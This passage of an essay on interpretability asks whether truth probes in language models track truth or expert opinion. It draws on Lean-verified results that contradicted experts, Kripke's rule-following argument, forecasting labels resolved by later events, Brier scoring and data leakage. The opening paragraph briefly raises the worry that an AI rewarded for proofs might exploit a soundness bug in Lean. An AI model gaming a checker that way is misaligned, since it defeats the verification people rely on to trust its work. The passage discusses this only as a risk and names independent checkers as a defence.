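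A soundness bug in Lean itself, a flaw that could let it accept a false proof, would work differently because it could help to "prove" either answer to a question. The label would then depend on which answer the prover was trying to show. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions such a bug and the worry that an AI rewarded for proofs might exploit one. Checking the proof with independently written checkers is a good defence, since they are unlikely to have the same flaw.

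### Proofs that contradicted the experts

Testing a probe on the Riemann hypothesis can't show whether the probe tracks truth or expert opinion, because most mathematicians already expected the hypothesis to be true. Some other results from the autumn of 2026 went against expectation.

One of them concerns multiplying two matrices, which here are square tables of numbers with n rows and n columns. The usual method takes about n³ steps, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found one that takes about n^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest power that any method can approach. It can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2, but OpenAI claims it is 9/4, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026). For matrices with 10,000 rows, n² is 100 million and n^(9/4) is a billion.

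The expectation that ω was 2 was widespread but not unanimous, and there was little evidence for it. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described opinions about it as "a sense of how the world should be". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) often hearing colleagues express extreme confidence in it. He was sceptical because he saw no strong argument for either answer. Nobody quoted here polled the field, so anyone who wants to use the claim as a contested item would need a better record of who believed what.

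In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof that ω is at most 9/4, and Pass (2026) proved the same bound with an explicit construction in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*. This bound still allowed ω = 2, which OpenAI ruled out in November by proving that ω is at least 9/4. According to Maier, a faster method could repeatedly compress networks that test whether a list contains duplicates, until they were smaller than such networks can be.

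OpenAI wrote this result in Lean. On 5 December, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reported rebuilding the code and running it through two independent checkers, which accepted it on the three standard axioms. Matching the Lean statement to the English one again took some judgment. Maier points out that the Lean version counts additions, subtractions and multiplications but, unlike the paper, doesn't allow division. Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division doesn't change the exponent over infinite number systems. The Lean code also doesn't cover the minimum number of operations that the paper gives for every particular n. So "The exponent is 9/4" has a computed label, while a sentence about the exact minimum for 10,000 rows has only an ordinary written proof.

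The other reversals concern two problems that researchers had long used as standards of difficulty. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network with n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. According to the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses, no method could lower these exponents. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both hypotheses in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, with methods that take n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the central algorithm and checked the main results in Lean.

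Experts had better reasons for these hypotheses than for ω = 2. Decades of attempts had produced only tiny speed-ups. Researchers had also shown that a fast method for either problem would follow from a fast method for a certain problem about triangles in networks. Many regarded that triangle problem as one of the most reliably hard in the field. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities and failed. They stress that the hypotheses "were made to be tested", so adopting one as a working assumption wasn't quite the same as believing it.

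Whether such statements are true can depend on their wording. With a million numbers, n^1.9992 is only 1.1% less than n², and the new method's hidden constants are enormous, so "3SUM takes about n² steps in practice" is as reasonable as it was before. "No method for 3SUM has an exponent below 2" is false. It is true if restricted to methods that only compare simple sums of up to three of the numbers, for which earlier researchers had proved a lower bound of n², so whoever writes the statement has to specify which methods it covers.

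| Statement | Common expert expectation in 2025 | Computed label |
|---|---|---|
| The exponent of matrix multiplication is 2 | true | false |
| No method for 3SUM has an exponent below 2 | true | false |
| No method for all-pairs shortest paths has an exponent below 3 | true | false |
| Every zeta zero outside the known series has real part 1/2 | true | true |

On the first three rows, a probe that tracks truth should output "false", and one that tracks expert opinion in 2025 should output "true". The test should also include the negations, because otherwise a probe that tends to output "false" for any technical statement would seem to track truth.

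No expert group set these labels. The people who wrote Lean's rules and Mathlib's definitions belong to much the same profession as those who expected the opposite results, so if their expectations had influenced the label for ω, it would more likely have been 2. The 3SUM result has a further check, of the kind Wedgwood's critics relied on for furnace temperatures. Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, reached an exponent below 2 by a different argument that takes about five pages.

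### What the model could have known

These statements are good for testing labels but harder to use for testing a probe. A model trained before October 2026 was trained on decades of papers that treat ω = 2 as likely and the 3SUM hypothesis as a safe assumption. If a probe on that model classifies "The exponent is 2" as true, we can't tell whether it is tracking expert opinion or the model's best estimate of the truth, because the two would reasonably have been the same.

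A model trained later has the opposite problem. Its training text includes the result that ω is 9/4, and experts have changed their minds, so truth and current expert opinion agree again. Only the outdated opinion still differs from the truth, much as in the cases of Darwin and the ether.

A model that can work out the answer for itself would avoid both problems. The AI systems that found these proofs had the answers before experts did. But by the end of a proof, the model has already written the conclusion, and a probe might respond to that text. A cleaner test would need a calculation short enough for the model to do while reading the statement, and an answer that surprises people.

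Probability puzzles might work. Take "Among five people, it is more likely than not that two were born in the same month". If all months are equally likely, the chance that all five months differ is

(12 × 11 × 10 × 9 × 8) / 12⁵ ≈ 0.38

so the chance of a match is about 62% and the statement is true. Researchers could generate thousands of new puzzles like this, compute the labels, ask people for their immediate answers, and keep the ones that most people get wrong. Unlike Bob's sums in the quirky models, these would be mistakes that people really make. The test would separate truth from untrained intuition, provided the researchers first confirmed that the model could do the calculations. It wouldn't separate truth from the opinion of anyone with a calculator.

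Few statements are available that experts themselves got wrong. Aaronson describes dozens of great open problems as being solved, but those that came out as expected, such as the Riemann hypothesis, are no use here. The reversals aren't independent of one another either. Alman and Vassilevska Williams' algorithm also overturned hypotheses about weighted cliques and several other problems, because earlier work had linked them. A dataset could turn these into dozens of statements, but they would provide little more than one test. Even with three independent statements, a probe that guessed at random would get all of them right one time in eight.

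### Whether correct addition depends on a community

A more radical objection, from the philosopher Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), is that even a sum depends on human agreement. Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum they had done before fits both rules, so the sceptic asks what makes 125, rather than 5, the answer that agrees with what they meant.

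Kripke argues that what a person is disposed to answer can't settle whether they mean addition, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, and some numbers are too long for anyone to add. Appealing to a machine doesn't help either, he argues. A real machine is finite and can break down, and we can call one of its outputs a malfunction only if we know what its designer meant it to compute, which raises the same question about the designer. Kripke concludes, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that no fact about an individual settles what that person means. We say that people mean addition when their answers agree well enough with the community's. If that is right, even a computed label seems to depend on a community.

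One reply is that the community has the same problem as the individual. Simon Blackburn pointed out that everyone's past sums combined are still finite in number, so they fit "quus" with some larger number in place of 57. Another reply draws on David Lewis, who held that some properties are more natural than others and therefore better candidates for what our words mean. On this view, "plus" means addition partly because addition is a more natural function than quaddition. Philosophers still dispute whether naturalness can help determine meaning in this way.

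Kripke's own position is also too weak to support the objection. He warns against reading it as the view that the correct sum is, by definition, whatever nearly everyone would answer. If everybody who added up a long column forgot to carry a one, they would all agree on an answer that was wrong by their own rules. Even if a community's practice determines which function "plus" stands for, its opinion about a particular sum can still be wrong.

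Matrix multiplication is a real case of this. Many mathematicians expected its exponent, ω, to be 2, but following their shared rules of proof led to 9/4. If those rules depend on a community, then the label does too in some sense, but it still contradicted what much of that community believed. An experiment on truth and consensus needs only that contradiction.

For truth probes, Kripke's puzzle is mostly the earlier problem of two properties that fit the same labels. Statements of the form "x is larger than y" are true exactly when they name the larger number first. Marks and Tegmark's plots suggest that smaller models didn't represent truth, the more general property. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the statements clustered by superficial features such as whether they contained "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions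 for "larger" and "smaller". Only the 70-billion-parameter model used the same direction for both. As with negation, adding new kinds of statement helps, and here at least researchers can be sure that the new labels are right.

### From mathematics to history and medicine

A probe that passed every test in this section, matching the calculation whenever intuition was wrong, might still be unreliable on disputed questions in history or medicine, mainly because a model may arrive at those answers in a different way. A model can learn a procedure for adding, so it can add two numbers that have never appeared together in a text. But it has no procedure for finding out who killed the princes in the Tower, who disappeared in London in 1483. It has only what people wrote about them, and some of those writers had reasons to blame Richard III.

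Most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid until the 1980s, when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium causes most of them. A model trained only on text from before their work could be perfect at arithmetic and still represent "Stress is the main cause of stomach ulcers" as true. A probe that read this representation correctly would label the false statement true, and testing the probe on arithmetic would not have revealed the error.

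Computing the labels for medical statements wouldn't solve this, because the program would need assumptions about the body. An epidemic simulation might output that closing schools would halve infections, but only because somebody entered a figure for how often children infect one another. If epidemiologists share a mistaken belief about that figure, the label will be based on it. Högberg and colleagues note that people sometimes describe simulated data as the "known truth" because they control how it is made. This is accurate for the simulated epidemic but not for a real one.

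Success in mathematics would show that a probe fitted to human-chosen examples can track something other than popular intuition, at least where the model has its own way of reaching the answer. It would be weaker evidence about other subjects, since a probe fitted to number comparisons worked on Spanish words but tracked political leaning on political claims. Failure would be more informative. If a model can do a calculation correctly and the probe's output still matches the intuitive answer, there is little reason to trust that probe on ulcers, where nobody can check its output by running a program.

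## Labels settled by later events

No program can work out who will win next year's election, but anyone can look up the result afterwards. A resolved label is one fixed by an event or measurement that came after somebody wrote the statement and after the model finished training. With such labels, researchers could compare a truth probe with human opinion on subjects outside mathematics:

1. Take a model whose training text ends on a known date.
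2. Write statements about events after that date, with a rule for settling each one.
3. Record the probe's output for each statement, and a forecast from a named group of people.
4. Wait for the events, then label the statements.
5. Score the probe and the people against the labels.

At step 3, the labels are not in the training text, and the forecasters do not know them. If the forecasters all overrate governments' chances of re-election, their forecasts will be worse, but the vote count will stay the same. A probe that repeats their opinion will lose points wherever they are wrong, whereas a probe scored on the Victorian physicians' labels would have gained points by repeating the physicians' mistakes.

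The forecasts should also date from around the model's cutoff, because forecasters who have read six months of news from after the cutoff have an advantage unrelated to what the probe tracks.

Herrmann and Levinstein exclude statements about future world events from their accuracy test. Researchers can label these statements once the events have happened, but nobody would expect a model to know the result of a future election. A probe that does badly on such statements may still be reading the model's beliefs correctly.

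### Scoring uncertain forecasts

Accuracy is a poor score for uncertain events, because it records only which side of a cut-off each forecast falls on. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, point out that forecasts of 0.55 and 0.95 make the same yes/no prediction with very different confidence. The usual alternative is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

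BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes, someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The Brier score rewards people for giving the probability they actually believe. If an event has a chance q of happening, the expected score of a forecast p is

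q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the best choice is p = q. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. For an event with a 60% chance, the expected score is 0.24 for a forecast of 0.6 and 0.40 for a forecast of 1, although both forecasts count as "yes". *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) uses the Brier score for its forecasting benchmark, Prophet Arena.

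Here is an invented example in which a probe and a crowd disagree about five statements.

| Statement | Probe | Crowd | Did it happen? | Probe's squared error | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The central bank will cut interest rates in March | 0.8 | 0.4 | yes | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| The governing party will hold the seat | 0.3 | 0.6 | no | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| The rail strike will end by Friday | 0.7 | 0.6 | yes | 0.09 | 0.16 |
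| The rocket will launch this month | 0.6 | 0.2 | no | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| The champion will lose the title match | 0.1 | 0.3 | no | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Average | | | | 0.118 | 0.202 |

The probe scores better than the crowd, but five questions are weak evidence that its forecasts are better. Even if the crowd's probabilities were all exactly right and the events were independent, the probe would still get the better score by luck about 23% of the time.

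A probe can also beat the crowd without containing any information the crowd lacks. Suppose the crowd gives 90% to each of a set of events, and 70% of them happen. The crowd's Brier score is 0.2² + 0.21 = 0.25. A probe that output 0.7 for every event would score 0.21, even though that output doesn't distinguish between the events. To check for this, researchers can compare AUCs, which depend only on how each forecaster ranks the events, or use earlier questions to correct the crowd's overconfidence.

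### Forecasting well and representing truth

If a probe beat a crowd over thousands of questions, and better calibration didn't explain it, the probe couldn't just be tracking that crowd's opinion. This would only show that the model's activations contain a good forecast. When the model processes "The central bank will cut interest rates in March", the decision is still in the future, so the model can at most represent how likely a cut is. A falling barometer predicts rain without representing whether any statement is true. Similarly, a probe might respond to whether a statement describes something that usually happens. Such a probe would forecast many events correctly, but it would also classify plausible falsehoods about the past as true.

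A probe trained on resolved questions learns whatever features predict events, so it is another forecasting system. A more interesting test would train a probe only on settled facts, such as Marks and Tegmark's cities and number comparisons, and then apply it to future events. If the probe's direction ranked those events more accurately than people did, the crowd's opinion couldn't explain the result. The direction might still represent what an exceptionally well-informed forecaster would think, which would be very hard to distinguish from the model's own best estimate.

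No published study appears to have compared a truth probe with human forecasters in this way. The closest is *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), which studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a language model with extra training in forecasting. The questions came from OpenForesight, a dataset introduced in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025). One question was where a rapper charged with a terror offence would have their first court hearing (the answer was Westminster Magistrates' Court). The prompt usually included summaries of news articles. The model gave an answer and said how confident it was, and a probe used the model's activations to predict whether the answer would turn out to be right.

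The model was overconfident. About 37% of its answers were right, while its average confidence was around 50%, and when it stated 93% confidence, it was right only 70% of the time. The probe corrected this overconfidence. Its probabilities differed from the actual share of right answers by 0.044 on average, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. But the probe was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.756 compared with 0.758 for the stated confidence.

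On another model, GLM-4.5-Air, the probe distinguished them better than the model's stated confidence did, with an AUC of 0.783 against 0.691. The advantage remained when Sarfati and colleagues removed cases in which the model had written a probability while reasoning. So for that model, the activations contained information about the outcome that was missing from its stated confidence.

Neither result bears directly on truth and consensus, because the researchers fitted the probes to outcomes and compared them with the model's own confidence rather than with people's. The results are also harder to interpret because Eternis-Forecaster was right 86–94% of the time when the news summaries contained the correct answer, but only 26–33% when they didn't. A probe might do fairly well just by detecting whether the model had found its answer in the articles.

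Li and colleagues tested six language models, without probes, on 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. They gave the models only the wording of each question and compared them with a constant forecast equal to the share of questions that resolved "yes". On the later half of the questions, the constant forecast scored 0.216, and four Claude models released in 2025 scored between 0.183 and 0.192. An older Qwen model with 32 billion parameters did about as well as the constant forecast, and one with 7 billion did worse.

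These differences are much smaller than the one in the invented example, which is why such tests need over a thousand questions. Li and colleagues didn't compare the models with Polymarket's prices, so the results don't show whether the models could do better than people.

### When the outcome leaks into the test

Li and colleagues describe the later half of their questions, which begins on 30 June 2025, as "post-cutoff". But they list a training cutoff of January 2026 for one of the Claude models, so its training data may include some of the outcomes. That model scored no better than the other Claude models, so any leak probably didn't help it much.

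Leaks are common because few researchers want to wait months for events to happen. They usually test a model on past events and assume it doesn't know the results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this goes wrong.

Stated cutoffs are unreliable. One version of GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023 and normally answered that it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When a prompt gave its cutoff as November, it gave the correct date of their meeting, 15 November. The date may have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit. Paleka and colleagues suggest using the model's release date instead, because the weights usually don't change after that.

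Search engines can also leak information about later events. A search limited to dates before October 2024 returned a page that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize announced that month. Including such a page in the prompt would be as bad for a probe as having the outcome in the training text.

The selection of questions can also reveal the answers. "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can resolve early only if the answer is "yes", so until 2036, a dataset of resolved questions can include it only if a war has occurred. At least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset had resolved early. Questions written afterwards from news reports have a similar problem. One was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even weak classifiers were over 80% accurate on yes/no questions from that dataset,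 so a probe could do well on them without representing anything about the events.

A common check for leaks is to see whether a model does better on events before its cutoff than on events after it. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check can't separate leaked outcomes from legitimate knowledge. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, and measured how much each model improved on the crowd:

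s = (c − Y)² − (P − Y)²

Here c is the crowd's forecast, P is the model's and Y is the outcome. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier questions, although none of the outcomes could have been in their training text. A model's training text is more relevant to events shortly after its cutoff than to events a year later. A sudden drop in performance exactly at the cutoff is better evidence of a leak, because background information should become less useful gradually.

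Even a slight leak has a large effect on the Brier score. Suppose a model would give an event a probability of 0.4 without the leak, and a half-remembered headline moves the forecast halfway towards the outcome. If the event happened, the forecast becomes 0.7 and the squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.09. In general, moving the forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome removes a fraction w(2 − w) of the squared error, so moving it halfway removes three quarters.

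Zhang and Stadie conclude that leaks inflate scores most on well-covered events whose outcomes surprised the crowd. These are also the events on which a probe that tracks truth should differ most from one that tracks the crowd, so a leak could easily look like evidence that the probe tracks truth. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't solve this, because models can't reliably judge which of their knowledge is too recent.

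Human forecasts can leak into training data as well. People had been betting since May 2023 on whether an AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and many had explained their reasoning online. If a model was trained on such discussions and its probe agrees with the crowd, the probe may have learned the crowd's opinion.

### Who decides what happened

Someone still has to decide whether an event satisfies the wording of a question. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) explains how Polymarket does this. Each question has a written rule. After the event, somebody proposes an outcome, and anyone can dispute it within a set time. Holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on any disputes.

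In one prediction market, people bet on whether Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. In June he attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) reports that some bettors called this a suit, while others objected that it lacked a tie or that the pieces didn't match. Under the market's rules, a consensus of credible reporting would decide the outcome. According to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, the first proposed answer was "yes", but after nine days and several disputes the answer was "no". By then people had traded $242 million. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* puts the final vote at 93% for "no" and 5% for "yes", weighted by the tokens each voter had staked.

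Everyone could see what Zelenskyy was wearing. If a dataset labelled "Zelenskyy wore a suit in June 2025" as false, the label would record a vote on the meaning of "suit" by people whose influence depended on how many tokens they held. A probe that output "true" would contradict the label without being wrong about anything that happened at the summit. A better statement would describe something observable, such as him wearing a tie.

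The suit market was one of many disputes, although Li and colleagues argue that having money at stake filters out ambiguous questions. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, June 2026) describes a market in which bettors argued, after an interim agreement, about whether the peace was "permanent". *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) notes that holders of many UMA tokens can influence results. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process is open to manipulation, a charge UMA's co-founder had rejected in the dispute over the suit market.

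Sometimes the facts and the meaning are both clear, but the market cannot fully record the outcome. At the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship, the organisers declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners, but the market could mark only one as the winner. Anyone who took labels from it would have recorded a true statement about the other player as false.

Disputes also delay the label, which can hide data leakage. The NATO summit took place in June, but the suit market didn't resolve until 8 July. If a model's training data ran to the end of June, it could have included descriptions of the outfit, but a researcher who went by the resolution date would have assumed that the outcome came after the training data ended. *Whether Is Not When* avoids this by dating each event from the first web report that satisfies the market's rule.

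Most disputes concern a small share of questions, which a researcher can drop. It is harder to correct for which questions people ask. Of the 1,502 later questions in Li and colleagues' sample, 536 were about sport, cryptocurrency or the weather, and only 98 were about politics or geopolitics. Events can also settle a question only if it has a deadline and a clear result, which excludes questions such as whether humans have free will. A probe's good score on football matches is weak evidence of how it would handle a disputed question in history.

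### Figures that change after the event

A label based on an official statistic can change when the agency revises its number, even if the wording of the question seems beyond dispute. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported that employers had added 147,000 jobs in June 2025. In August it reduced the estimate to 14,000, and in September it reported a loss of 13,000. The statement "US employment grew in June 2025" would therefore have been labeled "true" in July and August and "false" in September. The agency had received more replies from employers, but the actual number of jobs in June hadn't changed.

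Later revisions would not change the label if the statement were about a particular release, as in "The agency's first estimate for June will be above 100,000." But that statement is about a report rather than about jobs. If first estimates tend to be too high, a probe that tracked what the agency would publish would score higher than one that tracked employment. The more precise wording would therefore reintroduce a labeller's errors, in this case the agency's, into a test designed to exclude them.

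Companies revise their figures too. Paleka and colleagues cite the energy company Enron, which in 2002 drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998–2001. Many databases no longer show the original numbers, so a researcher who looks up the earnings today may get a different label from the one a bettor would have received at the time. A dataset of resolved labels should therefore store the source and date of each label.

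### Scientific claims and later trials

Evidence can also overturn a scientific claim years after experts have accepted it. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then randomly assigned patients to such drugs or a placebo. Of the 755 patients who took encainide or flecainide, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 in the placebo group for those two drugs.

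The doctors had expected the drugs to save lives, so their opinion couldn't have produced that result. They also knew how to count deaths. The label for the statement "More patients will die on the drugs than on the placebo" would therefore have depended very little on anyone's view of the drugs.

Labelling the general statement "These drugs increase the risk of death after a heart attack" takes more judgment, because somebody has to decide whether the trial's patients were typical, whether the doses matched ordinary practice, and whether chance could explain the difference. Here the difference was large and the conclusion has lasted. The evidence on hormone replacement therapy is less clear. Studies of women who chose the treatment suggested that it protected them from heart disease. In 2002, a large randomised trial, the Women's Health Initiative, reported more heart disease among women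 who took combined hormones than among those who took a placebo. Later analyses suggested that the risk depended on how soon after menopause a woman started treatment. A labeller in 2003 might have marked "Hormone therapy increases the risk of heart disease" as true, but a careful labeller today would probably want to know which women and which hormones it meant.

For general claims like this, a later trial replaces an older consensus with a newer one. The newer consensus deserves more trust if it changed because of a measurement that could have gone either way, but a label taken from it still depends on how experts interpreted that measurement. Labeling a statement about the trial's own result mostly avoids this problem. For example, "Most people won't benefit from taking multivitamins", which Herrmann and Levinstein exclude as unsettled, could become the statement that a named trial will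 find fewer heart attacks in the group taking vitamins.

In 2015, Anna Dreber and colleagues reported on markets in which psychologists had bet on whether published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments. The market prices pointed to the right outcome for 71% of the 41 completed repetitions. Researchers could give a probe similar statements before the results came in, then compare its accuracy with the psychologists'. Repeating a psychology experiment may take only months, but a large medical trial can take years. Researchers could save a model's weights until the results arrived, but by then few people would still use that model.
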